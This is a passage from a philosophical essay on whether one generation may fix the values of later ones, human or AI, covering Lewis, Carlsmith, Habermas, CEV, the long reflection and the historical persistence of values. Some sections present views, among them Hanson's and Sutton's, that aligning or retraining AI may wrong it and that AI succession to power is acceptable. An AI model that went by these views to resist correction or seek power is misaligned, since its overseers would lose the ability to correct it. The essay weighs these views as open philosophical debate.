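Carlsmith also argues that the conditioners would still have values to choose by. Someone who loves joy can ask whether to make later people love cruelty instead, and can answer no, because that would lead to a crueller world. Lewis would object that this person is using the love of joy to judge the love of joy. But the person is using their present love of joy to choose between two things that people might love in the future, and that isn't confused. Similarly, a mother can decide whether to teach honesty while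 still caring about it herself.

The anti-realist still has trouble telling teaching apart from conditioning. If two people disagree about what ultimately matters, and no fact could settle it, then persuasion looks like another way of altering a brain. Resolving to change people only in ways they would endorse from their own point of view doesn't help with young children, who don't have a settled one. Carlsmith imagines a parent who wonders whether a child is at heart a follower of Ayn Rand, the novelist who praised selfishness, and would on reflection despise the lessons about sharing. There is probably no answer, because the child isn't yet anything so definite, but the parent still has to teach something.

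By Lewis's standard, that parent is a poultry-keeper too unless the Tao exists. Carlsmith takes this as a sign that the standard is too broad. Realism also doesn't settle which methods are acceptable. Even if one morality were true, its believers wouldn't be entitled to hold people down and rewire them until they agreed.

### Being somebody's project

In *The Future of Human Nature*, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas (2003) wrote about parents who might one day choose their children's genes. He thought people can see themselves as shaping their own lives partly because nobody designed them. A woman who learned that her parents had picked her character might feel that she was their project and find it hard to think of herself as their equal. She could still do everything an undesigned person could do, but the harm would lie in how she understood herself and her relation to her makers. That relation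 is also one-sided, since she can never design them.

Habermas makes an exception for medical treatment, where a doctor can presume the patient's consent. Metapsychology's review of *The Future of Human Nature* explains that nobody could rationally refuse treatment for an extremely serious disability. It is hard to say whether sympathy falls under this exception, because a callous person may not experience callousness as an affliction, though the people nearby often do. Asking the designed person afterwards doesn't help much, since a sympathetic person will probably be glad of her sympathy and a callous one may be just as glad to be without it.

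Cultures face a similar limit in his account. They survive by convincing each new generation, which can say no, and he thinks "nature reserves" for cultures are neither possible nor desirable. Making sympathy permanent by design would be like setting up a nature reserve for it.

Habermas's case rests partly on a prediction about how designed people would feel, and he could be wrong. They might think no more about having been designed than people now think about whether their parents planned to have them. But the inequality between designers and the people they design would exist even if it troubled nobody.

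### Our values may be mistaken

*Longtermism and the Ethics of Intergenerational Meddling*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that if people in the nineteenth century had chosen our values, they might have made their colonial hierarchies, gender roles and treatment of animals permanent. It asks why we should think ourselves any wiser. It also describes hypothetical descendants who live in digital pods with artificial lovers and consider this the best life there is. We might want to prevent that future, but perhaps only because it offends our tastes. The essay recommends acting like gardeners, who look after the soil without knowing exactly what will bloom, rather than like architects.

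Our ancestors' bad record is one reason for doubt. Dale and Saad (2024) discuss a more systematic one in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*. Imagine believing that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learning that you believe this because you were given a pill designed to produce the belief. The belief might still be true by coincidence, but you would no longer be justified in holding it. An evolutionary debunking argument treats natural selection as the pill. Selection shaped our values but doesn't track moral truth, so our values are unjustified.

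Some philosophers apply this argument to every value at once. If they are right, nobody can make even a reasonable guess about which values to give an AI. Telling the AI to follow whatever morality is true wouldn't help, because choosing that instruction is also a value judgement, which the argument would discredit too. Dale and Saad consider these global arguments the least plausible kind. It may be more reasonable to reject an argument that would overturn most of what we believe than to accept it. A global argument also can't help someone who thinks that choosing for successors is presumptuous, since the belief that we shouldn't impose on other people would be as unjustified as the rest.

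Narrower debunking arguments are more useful here. Dale and Saad cite Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who argue that evolution undermines selfish values but not impartial concern for everyone's good. Other philosophers have aimed similar arguments at the desire for retribution and at our preference for our own species. If sympathy evolved because it helped relatives and allies, as Yudkowsky thinks, then selection explains why a mother cares more about her own son's burnt hand than about another boy's, and we don't need to suppose that her son's pain matters more. A narrow debunking argument would discredit the favouritism but not the concern. Whether it would also discredit wider concern is open to dispute, because that concern may be family feeling that has spread beyond its original purpose.

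How much this matters depends on the size of the error. Dale and Saad distinguish values that are slightly off, which might still lead to tolerable results, from values that are wrong in ways that matter immensely from a moral standpoint. Giving an AI badly mistaken values could cause a moral catastrophe, though they add that it might be no worse than the catastrophes we cause by acting on the same values ourselves. They also ask whether a debunking argument leaves a way to correct the values it undermines. If it does, people have a reason to correct their sympathy before passing it on and to let successors correct it further, but not a reason to pass on nothing.

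Debunking arguments are less of a threat to an anti-realist. Nobody tries to debunk the rules of etiquette by explaining where they came from, because we already think the rules depend on our attitudes.

### Let the children choose

Robin Hanson objects on behalf of the successors themselves. In a 2023 *Quillette* essay, he writes that people who demand that every AI be perfectly aligned are really asking for AIs that are "totally eternally enslaved or mind-controlled". He argues that AIs will literally be our descendants. He counts as a "gene" anything in a person that shapes the behaviour of that person and their descendants, and says that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. AIs that inherit human culture therefore carry our genes, and will tend to pass them on to the AIs they help to build. Hanson thinks it is a mistake to turn our evolved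 fear of strange and powerful rivals on our own children. He compares it to forbidding anyone to leave Earth because people in space would eventually outnumber those who stayed.

One weakness of Hanson's argument is that it appeals to what natural selection would favour. Selection favours whatever spreads, which gives nobody a moral reason to want it to spread, and the debunkers would say this is why we shouldn't trust selection. Another weakness is that the inheritance he welcomes comes from developers, who shape AIs on purpose by deciding which behaviour to reward. His objection is more persuasive against keeping control of mature minds than against giving them values at the start.

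Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for success), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that succession to AI or to augmented humans is inevitable. He argued that no government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how the world should go, and that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions and won't stop at the human level. Over time, he said, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. Sutton sees this as one of the great transitions of the universe, from things that copy themselves to things that somebody designs. He thinks we can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified.

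He also warned against feeling entitled, as if things should always go well for humans because they were here first. He called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future develop as one wants, because people want different futures and will end up fighting over them. He would rather people worked on goals closer to home, such as their families. In *The future of AI*, a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) argued against centralised control based on fear, for both AIs and people.

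Patel accepted the four steps but did not find them comforting. He said that Nazis were human too, and nobody would feel easy about handing power to a generation of Nazis just because they were family. He added that someone in Russia in the 1900s might have agreed that the country needed change, but should have asked what kind before supporting it. Parents who have no plan for their children's careers, he said, still try to raise them to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone could agree on. Patel said there probably aren't, but that people can still give their children a good education.

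Sutton didn't really resist this. He said only that change should be voluntary. In IBM's *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*, an interview in Japanese, he says that children learn compassion and fairness from adults who show them, and that AIs can learn values in the same way. So he does expect people to influence what their successors value, but he objects to using control to do it. If the succession is inevitable, though, it is hard to see how it could be voluntary, because people who don't want it can't decline.

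### People who would not otherwise exist

Carlsmith tests the charge of tyranny with a story about a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Alice, a paperclip maximiser. You can divert it to another button, which will create Bob, who loves joy and beauty and would be very glad to exist. If you divert it, Lewis would call you a tyrant unless you were acting under the Tao, but it is hard to find a victim, because Alice never existed and Bob got what he would have wanted. This is different from creeping into Alice's house at night and altering her brain so that she cares about joy.

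Most influence on distant generations affects which people will exist. The philosopher Derek Parfit made this point, now known as the non-identity problem. Each person grows from one particular egg and sperm, so if a couple conceive a month later, they have a different child. Any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, and after enough generations nobody alive would have existed without it. Suppose people today reform every school to make their descendants kinder, and three centuries later a woman resents being so kind. She can't complain that the reformers made her kinder than she would otherwise have been, because without the reform she would not have existed.

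The distinction between changing existing people and creating new ones is a real answer to anyone who thinks of steering as mass brainwashing. As a general defence, though, it would also excuse a generation that used up every resource and left its descendants poor and sick, provided that their lives were still worth living. Most people think such a generation would have done wrong. Carlsmith himself doubts that anyone can easily build a consistent ethics on the distinction, which makes killing a person very different from never creating one.

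It also doesn't cover successors who live for a very long time. An uploaded human who has existed for a thousand years is already somebody, and perhaps so is an AI that its makers keep updating. Changing such a mind's values is therefore like changing Alice's.

### Whether a chosen origin reduces freedom

Lewis assumed that the more one generation decides about the next, the less freedom the next one has. To test this, Carlsmith supposes that whoever you create will receive a machine that can make either joy or paperclips. You create Bob because you can predict that he will use it to make joy. Bob then thinks about it for as long as he likes. Nobody threatens him, and no device in his brain punishes thoughts of paperclips. He could make paperclips, but he makes joy because he prefers it.

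Carlsmith thinks Bob is as free as anyone. Two people could have identical bodies, brains and surroundings even though one arose by chance and a powerful being created the other because it foresaw that she would pursue her present career. If freedom depends on what a person is like and what stands in her way, either both are free to quit their jobs or neither is. It would be strange if a person had to find out whether she was designed before she knew whether she could resign. This view is a form of compatibilism, which holds that people can choose freely even though their choices have causes. Some philosophers think instead that a choice with a full causal explanation is never free. But then undesigned people aren't free either, and the conditioners are not to blame for Bob's lack of freedom.

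This seems right as a reply to Lewis, but it does less to answer Habermas, who never said that the designed woman would have fewer options. The two identical people are equally able to resign, but only one has a maker who chose her for a purpose, and she may mind that. How much she should mind probably depends on what the maker does next. She has a serious complaint if he expects her to serve him, but if he gave her a concern for other people and then left her to live among them as an equal, his position is much closer to an ordinary parent's.

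### What happens if nobody steers

If there are future minds, their values will come from somewhere, even if a person who finds it presumptuous to choose those values refuses to take part. Carlsmith says that two sources remain when you step back: unintended processes, such as natural selection, and other people who are still trying to shape the future. It is hard to see why those people would have a better right to do so than you, and Lewis would have to call them tyrants too.

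Carlsmith grants that unintended processes have one advantage. Only agents can dominate others, so a future that comes about by chance contains no oppressor at that stage. Someone who thinks oppression is much worse than bad luck could reasonably accept somewhat worse values to avoid it. But natural processes also produced smallpox, dementia and parasitic wasps. If Hanson is right about how fast values drift, a generation that avoids dominating its successors by doing nothing may still be condemning them to something it would find horrifying.

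Carlsmith adds that the contrast between nature and human choice is partly an illusion, because people are part of nature and so their choices are too. This is true, but it settles very little, because a dictator's choices are equally part of nature.

### Rewriting minds that already exist

The objection in the case of Alice in her bed still stands, and AI developers can't assume that it doesn't apply to them. Training alters a system repeatedly rather than creating a finished Bob at the push of a button, so partway through, the system may already have values it would prefer to keep. If such a system matters morally, further training could amount to brainwashing. Some philosophers whom Dale and Saad cite think such AIs might be owed a say in their own values.

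Carlsmith thinks anti-realists can oppose brainwashing as firmly as anyone. It matters whether the other person has agreed, understands what they are agreeing to and is free to leave. The method also matters. He is happy for people to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his neurons directly.

Carlsmith allows exceptions in defence of others. Suppose a Nazi is about to kill five children, and the only way to stop him is a dart that would permanently make him kind. Carlsmith argues that if shooting him dead would be permissible, so is using the dart. This is because he is about to commit murder, not just because his values differ from ours. In a companion essay, Carlsmith imagines a peaceful, law-abiding sect whose members spend their money on making paperclips, which they stack in boxes in their backyards. A liberal society should leave them alone,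 as it does stamp collectors.

A successor without sympathy could resemble either the Nazi or the sect. If it kept its agreements and hurt nobody, people might have been right not to create it, but once it existed they would have no right to force sympathy on it. If it ran suffering minds on its own computers because it didn't care about their pain, people could intervene, just as the police can enter a private house where someone is abusing a child. But the intervention would be aimed at the cruelty, so if people could stop that without changing the successor's values, they would need a further reason to change them.

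### The contented loyalists

Carlsmith mentions another case that his distinctions don't resolve. A dictator fills the future with happy copies of himself, all deeply loyal to his regime. This looks like tyranny over the future, yet the dictator hasn't rewritten anyone, because none of the copies existed before. The copies are glad to be alive, and they are free by compatibilist standards, since each does what he wants and nobody threatens him.

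The political writers can explain why. The copies will never repeal the regime's laws, but only because the dictator made sure they wouldn't want to, so leaving the laws in place isn't the evidence of consent that Paine took it to be. If the regime is making a terrible mistake, its citizens are unlikely to notice, and Kant held that no generation may take from the next the power to notice and correct mistakes. Other people who would have liked a share in the future also have a complaint, because the dictator has left no room for the successors they might have had.

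Supporters of instilling sympathy need to explain how their plan differs from a dictator's plan to instill loyalty, since a galaxy of kind people who all came from one design would also be uniform and content. Their best answer is probably that sympathy directs attention to whoever is suffering, including people who disagree with the founders, while loyalty serves the person who instilled it. Even so, founders who made their own idea of kindness impossible to question would be committing the same wrong as the dictator, though with better intentions.

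### Haste

Carlsmith lists many ways in which the makers of new minds could go wrong even if they have every right to make them. The makers may give the minds values that they would reject after more thought, or misjudge what minds with those values will do. The new minds may be unhappy with their values, or be owed resources and rights that their makers can't provide. Creating such a mind, like having a child, can't be undone, and Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky, who says of creating AIs that matter morally, "I'm not ready to be a father".

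He concludes that our civilisation is nowhere near ready to use the influence that very capable AI might give it, least of all in a rush. This objection is weaker than Lewis's, because it would no longer apply if people became wise and fair enough. It may be the most important one in practice, since the technology for lasting control could arrive long before that wisdom does. In the meantime, Kant's allowance for temporary rules would let a generation make a short-term arrangement that stays open to public criticism. Some people would extend this into a long period of reflection before anyone settles anything for good.

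### The objectors' own stake

Calling a choice presumptuous implies that it wrongs somebody, and most of the people it could wrong here are successors. Paine was angry on behalf of people not yet born, and Kant wrote that renouncing enlightenment for posterity would trample on a sacred right of humanity. Someone who cared nothing about successors might think planning for them wastes money, but would have little reason to find it insolent.

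This gives the objectors an interest in what successors value. Suppose our generation imposes nothing on the next, but the next has no such scruples and uses new technology to make obedient descendants. Everyone who comes later then lives under the rule that Paine hated, and our restraint has only postponed it. His principle protects the unborn only if each generation accepts it, so anyone who holds it for their sake has a reason to want later generations to accept it.

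Sympathy may not need to last. Kant appeals to a right, and a successor without any feelings could respect rights. Sympathy can even lead people to meddle, as when a mother who can't bear to see her son hurt still runs his life when he is forty. But respecting rights depends on recognising who has them, and a successor that didn't care at all about unfamiliar minds would have little motive to find out whether they had rights.

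An objector can avoid the problem by treating the rule as one about personal conduct: I must not dominate my successors, whatever they do to theirs. People hold rules like this about lying, and refuse to tell one lie even to prevent several others. The position is consistent, but anyone who takes it must accept a future full of tyrants as long as somebody else created them. Lewis wouldn't have agreed to that, because he was horrified by what would become of everyone after the conditioners.

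Objectors who want their principle to last can't make it unalterable without violating it. They can argue for it, set an example and, as Patel suggests, bring up children in it. But people who design minds from scratch have to give them some starting values, and a mind that starts with no concern for others has no obvious reason to leave its own successors free.

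## The case for choosing how values change, not what they become

The middle position is to give successors a good method of changing their minds and let them reach their own conclusions. A teacher can train students to test theories, and accept that they may one day reject the teacher's own. The starting values that people give a designed mind can likewise include standards for revising the rest, like the metamorals that Yudkowsky wants successors to inherit. A review in Prospect of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* calls such standards "meta-values" and recommends encouraging reason, reflection and empathy.

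### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asks what a superintelligent AI should do if its builders could make it pursue any goal. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. Giving Fred box A does what he said but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew better, and he wants the AI to work out the volition of humanity as a whole.

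To do this, the AI would model every living person and predict how their wishes would change under certain improvements. It would correct mistakes of fact, like Fred's about the diamond, and allow for more and better thinking and for changes people want to make in themselves. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but says it is because Steve hurts people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. If a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, the AI would leave it out of Fred's volition. The AI would also model how people influence one another as they mature, since values don't develop in isolation.

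The AI then acts only where the predicted wishes agree. It weighs how strong a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a weak and confused preference held by 60 percent of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent. The AI should trust a prediction less if it has several possible outcomes, contradicts itself, or is so far from people's present views that they couldn't understand it. It should also need less evidence to prevent something people would object to than to bring about something they would want. If our distant selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, that is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but a fairly good reason to stop anyone from destroying it all.

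If people decided after all this that they wanted a different method or no such AI, the AI would rewrite itself or shut down. Yudkowsky therefore regards the scheme as a starting procedure for finding its own replacement. He changed his mind about the rules for weighing agreement while writing the essay, because a requirement to compromise may be impossible to remove if the procedure starts with it.

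Yudkowsky had two reasons for not writing good values directly into an AI. A list of ten principles would leave out most of the hundreds of drives in human psychology, and whoever wrote it might be wrong. In a later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he imagines that the ancient Greeks had invented superintelligence and told it to maximise glorious deaths in battle. He thinks they would have done better to have it find out what they would want if they knew more and had heard more arguments, and that we should do the same. He also says there that the scheme is far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI.

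In 2004 Yudkowsky named sympathy among the things he valued most, yet he refused to give it a special place in the procedure. He argued that the AI need not be told to extrapolate people's compassion and ignore their hatred, because human minds already contain the judgement that compassion is better, and the AI can find it there. This argument works only if enough people hold that judgement and would keep it on reflection.

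### The long reflection

Toby Ord, a philosopher, and MacAskill want people to do the reflecting themselves. *For A Deep Reflection* opens with a passage from *The Precipice* in which Ord describes a time when humanity has made itself safe from destroying its own future and can take its time considering what it really wants. He calls this the Long Reflection.

MacAskill described the long reflection in more detail in interviews that MichaelA (2020) collected in *Quotes about the long reflection*. People would first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing. Then perhaps ten billion of them would spend 10,000 years debating what is valuable, without settling the stars or committing civilisation to any one plan. If civilisation lasts a billion years, this is like spending seven hours of an eighty-year life deciding what to do with it. AI systems would supply arguments and perhaps new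 kinds of experience, but people would make the judgements, at least at first. MacAskill thought it would be reckless to tell a very clever AI to work out what is right and then do it.

MacAskill's main reason for choosing how values change, rather than what they become, is that we have probably made moral mistakes as bad as Aristotle's defence of slavery. But reflection might also make values worse. On the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Will MacAskill*, Patel suggested that if our present values are unusually good by luck, another thousand years of change might bring them back towards the average. MacAskill replied that moral change isn't simply random, because the best arguments influence it, though he called this a "weak force". Reflection would therefore need protection from stronger forces, including selection, which would keep favouring whoever stopped debating and started expanding.

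The preparations could also settle too much. EA Forum's *Long reflection* reports the objection that making civilisation safe and keeping its options open may not be separate stages. A worldwide surveillance system, for example, might prevent extinction, but its designers would have made a lasting choice before the debate began. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, points out that careful and compassionate people who are willing to change course are the least likely to cause a disaster. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where such people never gain control. Leaving the question of sympathy to a long reflection doesn't help in those cases.

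MacAskill also listed a better ability to empathise among the improvements that seem good on any moral view. Empathy would help people understand the minds they were arguing about, but a person can understand others without caring about them. If the organisers also require participants to have sympathy, they have already favoured some moral views over others. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) now treats the long reflection as only one version of "viatopia", his word for a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future without knowing in advance what that future is.

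### Choosing for a self who will change

Both proposals let later judgements overrule present ones, and individuals face a similar problem. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes it in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), which draws on his book of the same name. He had spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. Someone who doesn't much want to be a parent may come to value parenthood above almost everything once the child arrives. The usual view that people should choose according to what they value gives no answer when the choice will change their values.

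Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding on behalf of them all. The present self has a duty to give some weight to the values of future selves, because they will live with the result. It may have a similar duty to past selves if their sacrifices made its position possible. Perhaps it is also allowed to favour its own values a little. Pettigrew doesn't think these duties determine the exact weights.

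The weights can decide the matter. Suppose a nurse is choosing between an office job and a children's burns ward. The office job wouldn't change her values, and she would score it 8 out of 10 both now and later. She scores the ward only 5 now, but working there would change her, and she would come to score it 10. If her present values have weight w and her later values have weight 1 − w, the totals are

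office = 8w + 8(1 − w) = 8

ward = 5w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 5w

The ward is better if w is below 0.4. With equal weights, the office scores higher, at 8 to 7.5. A younger self who went without holidays for years to train as a nurse would have scored the ward 9 and the office 4. If that self is included with a weight of 0.2 and the other two have 0.4 each, the ward scores higher, at 7.8 to 7.2. These comparisons assume that a 10 means the same thing to each self, which is hard to establish even within one life.

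A generation can face the same choice about its successors. Suppose one plan passes on sympathy, and both the present generation and its successors score it 8. The other plan produces successors who delight in perfect order and feel nothing for each other. The present generation scores that plan 1, and the successors would score it 10, so if the present generation's score has weight w, the plan's total is 10 − 9w. If the present generation and nine later ones count equally, w is 0.1, and the plan without sympathy wins by 9.1 to 8.

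A dictator's plan to fill the future with loyal copies of himself could win in the same way, since giving later values a lot of weight favours whoever creates the most easily satisfied successors. The nurse's case is different because she will exist whichever job she takes. The lovers of order would never exist under the other plan, so it could not disappoint them. It also seems to matter *why* later people would hold their values. Satisfaction that comes from learning something deserves more weight than engineered satisfaction, and the middle position needs a procedure that can distinguish the two.

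### What a procedure takes for granted

Carlsmith doubts that anyone can define good reflection without relying on some of the values it is supposed to examine. Even full information, which sounds neutral, would turn a person into something very strange. He imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain that wants to fill the world with tiny machines that bounce light around in intricate patterns. When Carlsmith asks whether the result is conscious, this other self says the closest short answer is no, and insists that creating happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. It may have seen something precious that he can't see, or it may have become, by his standards, no better than a paperclip maximiser.

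The order in which people encounter ideas may matter too. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist may call this brainwashing before reading the novel but would call it insight afterward. If everyone in a long reflection read it in the first year, egoists would conduct the rest of the debate.

People could avoid some of this by using whatever procedure they already favour, but they may be torn between several, or favour a bad one. They could use the procedure they would favour after ideal reflection, but that is circular, like choosing a voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system. Carlsmith doesn't conclude that anything goes. Quite different procedures might lead to many of the same conclusions, and he thinks none of his remotely plausible idealised selves would want to torture cats. He would treat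 those selves as advisers whom he is free to ignore.

It can matter whether a procedure extrapolates people's wishes before or after looking for agreement among them. A commenter on *CEV*, a forum post about Yudkowsky's scheme, argued that the further you extrapolate those wishes, the harder it is to find agreement. The commenter would first find what humanity agrees on now and extrapolate only that.

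Somebody also has to decide who takes part. Yudkowsky would include all living humans, even infants and tribes who have never heard of AI, but not animals or the dead. He argues that if animals should have a say, the extrapolated humans can give them one, whereas including them from the start might be a mistake that nobody could undo. Until then, animals would depend on people who cared about them. He thinks a small but determined minority would be enough to protect them, because few others would gain much from hurting animals.

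That depends on the rules for bargaining. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a warning, which he credits to Thomas Cederborg, about a proposal in which the alternative to agreement is a lottery for absolute power. Suppose 1 percent of people would use that power to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as a heaven is good. For the other 99 percent, the lottery is worth

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

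which is slightly worse than an empty universe. They would give up nearly everything to avoid it, so the cruel 1 percent could take the whole future.

MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss a related danger in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Someone who doesn't care about animals can extort resources from someone who does by threatening to mistreat animals. If the rules permit such threats, sympathetic people could lose most of their influence before anyone has debated whether sympathy is worth keeping.

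### Whether reflection would bring people together

MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that reflection would lead most people to the same view. Nearly everyone now agrees that health and wealth are good, but both are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may end once everybody has plenty of them. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and more of it may take them much further apart, like walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions.

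Forethought's essay argues that if moral realism is true, good arguments might draw people towards one view, but some would not act on it and others would prefer not to learn what it was. Anti-realists have less reason to expect agreement. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on what happiness is and which experiences are best, including many no human has had. They might also reflect in different ways, for instance by giving different weights to intuition and simplicity. Many people may not want open-ended reflection at all. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook, and people with superintelligent advisers could do the same.

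Sympathy might be easier to agree on than most values. Yudkowsky observed that hostile groups' wishes cancel each other out, while Gandhi's and Martin Luther King's reinforce each other because both men loved everyone. But classical and negative utilitarians disagree even though both are concerned about suffering.

Disagreement needn't ruin the future if people can trade. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, a majority with ordinary moral views turns the Milky Way into a utopia and leaves the other galaxies to a minority of utilitarians. Similarly, people who cared about digital minds could offer everyone else something in return for treating those minds well. This would protect the minds even if most of society had no sympathy for them, as long as those who cared had something to trade and the rules prevented threats.

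### Openness is a choice too

MacAskill wants the values that guide the future to be "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory". The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, objects that anyone who promotes these values acts as a legislator for humanity without asking the living, let alone the unborn. Taking moral disagreement seriously would mean tolerating people who are closed-minded and dislike moral risk. A believer whose faith forbids revising certain commandments might find a civilisation devoted to moral experiment repugnant, and would resent having to take part. Lewis's complaint about conditioners also applies, since one generation can instil in another a taste for revising one's values.

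Yudkowsky admits that handing the decision to humanity is still a decision, but he argues that some choices are easier to reverse than others. An open society can close if it concludes that it should, but one that begins closed may never be able to open. Carlsmith adds that pluralism and tolerance are among our own values, so passing those values on needn't mean imposing one way of life.

This is a reasonable answer to the believer, who can live by fixed commandments among neighbours who don't. It doesn't satisfy someone who thinks *nobody* should question the commandments. An open procedure has to overrule that person, so its supporters should admit it isn't neutral between the two.

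### If the procedure discarded sympathy

Suppose people hold a long reflection under rules that everyone considers fair. After 10,000 years, they conclude that caring about others' suffering was a useful habit for weak animals and that their successors should be made without it. They no longer see why anyone should help those who suffer, which is different from finding a better way to help.

Yudkowsky takes a similar possibility seriously. If only 20 percent of people would turn out to be kind on reflection, the rest might vote to let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them. He thinks that rewriting the procedure to prevent this would amount to taking over the world, but he would let the programmers, or a "Last Judge" they appoint, look at the predicted outcome and refuse to go ahead. He would also let them try another procedure, but no more than about three in all,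 because if they kept trying until they liked the outcome, they would be choosing it themselves.

Our horror at an outcome is weak evidence that the procedure has failed, because even the best future would probably contain something that horrified us. Yudkowsky remarks that most American abolitionists of 1800 would have been horrified by interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that.

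For a moral realist, the verdict is evidence, and its strength depends on how often the procedure goes wrong. Suppose the founders begin with a 1 percent credence that sympathy ought to go. If it ought to go, the procedure has a 90 percent chance of saying so. If it ought to stay, there is still a 5 percent chance that drift or a seductive bad argument will produce the same verdict. The founders' credence should then rise to

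0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

They should look again but not yet give up sympathy. If the long reflection had only a 0.1 percent chance of reaching this verdict if it were false, their credence in the verdict should rise to about 0.9. But nobody has run a long reflection before, so it would be hard to believe that its error rate was that low.

If anti-realism is true, the verdict can't reveal a hidden moral fact to the founders. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self. Founders who still care about suffering can likewise reject a pitiless verdict, although by then the people who reached it may be running the world.

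The founders might therefore want to protect sympathy in advance, and could do so by making it a fixed limit that no verdict could remove. This gives the strongest protection, but it also preserves the founders' misunderstandings of suffering and of which minds can suffer. Kant thought unalterable creeds of this kind were void. Yudkowsky guessed that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. At that rate, a single permanent rule about sympathy would have about a 30 percent chance of being mistaken.

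If sympathy is only a starting point, successors are free to correct it. Anyone who wanted to abolish it would first have to persuade people who had it, and those people would have a reason to refuse. But they might give it up gradually. If each generation approved a change that left its successors with 98 percent of its own concern for strangers, only about 36 percent of the original concern would remain after fifty generations, even though no generation had approved a large reduction.

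Sympathy could also be a condition for taking part. Yudkowsky suggests something like this as a fallback, for use if the people who built the AI would, on reflection, find humanity's verdict intolerable. The AI would then run the procedure again, leaving out any part of a person that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. He argues that those who lose their say can't fairly complain, since they would have done the same to everyone else. His test is for regard for others, so an unfeeling mind that respected people's wishes might pass it. A test for sympathy itself would exclude such a mind, along with callous people who have never hurt anyone. Either test would need examiners who could recognise an imitation. And if only the sympathetic can vote, a vote to keep sympathy would be little evidence that it deserves to be kept.

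A starting point with one safeguard seems to have the smallest drawbacks of these options. Successors could change sympathy as they liked, as long as some minds always kept it and had enough power to object and to restore it elsewhere. The founders would still be imposing something, since those minds would have to exist whether or not anyone wanted them. But a later generation that discovered that giving up sympathy had been a mistake could relearn it from those minds.

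## How well values have been passed on between human generations

Hanson expects values to change too fast for anyone to hold on to them, while Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the right technology could preserve them for millions of years. Human history includes no test of that technology, but it shows what people have managed with upbringing, custom and law. A value that has lasted for centuries is some evidence that people can choose the values of later generations, but only if somebody was trying to make it last. Otherwise it shows only that earlier generations influence later ones, which hardly anyone disputes.

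### Parents and children

Most children grow up among people who share their parents' values, so it is hard to tell what they learned at home. Immigrants' children are a useful exception, because most of their neighbours come from a different society than their parents. According to Voigtländer and Voth's *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), the economists Fernández and Fogli found that birth rates in the parents' home country still influence how many children the immigrants' children have. Immigrants therefore seem to pass on something about family life. But family size is only a rough guide to values, the children may have learned from neighbours as well as parents because immigrants often settle near one another, and the finding covers only one generation.

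A strong correlation between parents' and children's values can also hide a decline from one generation to the next. Suppose researchers scored parents and their grown children for sympathy. A high correlation would mean that the most sympathetic parents tended to have the most sympathetic children. If every child scored exactly one point below their parent, the correlation would be perfect even though sympathy was falling with each generation.

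Resemblance within families fades quickly too. If the correlation between parents and children is 0.5, and grandparents influence grandchildren only through the parents, the correlation falls to 0.25 after two generations and about 0.03 after five, or roughly 125 years. When a value lasts much longer than that in one place, neighbours, churches, schools or festivals have probably helped to pass it on.

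### Six centuries of antisemitism

When the plague reached Germany in 1348, people in many towns accused Jews of poisoning the wells and murdered them. Voigtländer and Voth studied 325 towns that had a Jewish community both then and between the world wars. They compared the about 72 percent that had a pogrom in 1348–50 with the rest on six signs of antisemitism between 1920 and 1945, including votes, deportations and attacks on synagogues.

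In German towns that had a medieval pogrom, attacks on Jews in the 1920s were six times as likely as in towns that hadn't had one, and the Nazi Party's share of the 1928 vote was one and a half times as high. Würzburg, which had a pogrom during the plague, gave the Nazis 6.3 percent of its vote in 1928, while Aachen, which had no recorded medieval violence against Jews, gave them 1 percent.

The sixfold difference is less impressive than it sounds, because only about 20 of the towns had any attacks in the 1920s. More than nine in ten of the towns with a medieval pogrom had no attacks in the 1920s. The correlation between medieval and 1920s pogroms was 0.17, so the medieval pogroms account for only about 3 percent of the variation in the later ones. Still, that is a strong link after 23 generations. If it weakened by the same proportion each generation, the correlation from one generation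 to the next must have been about 0.93, much higher than in the family example.

Voigtländer and Voth think this happened partly because few people moved. Half of the towns had no more than about 9,000 inhabitants even in 1933, and marriages between towns were fairly rare. The connection was weaker in cities with a tradition of long-distance trade and in cities that grew quickly after 1750. Geographical remoteness by itself made no difference.

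### The slave trade and mistrust

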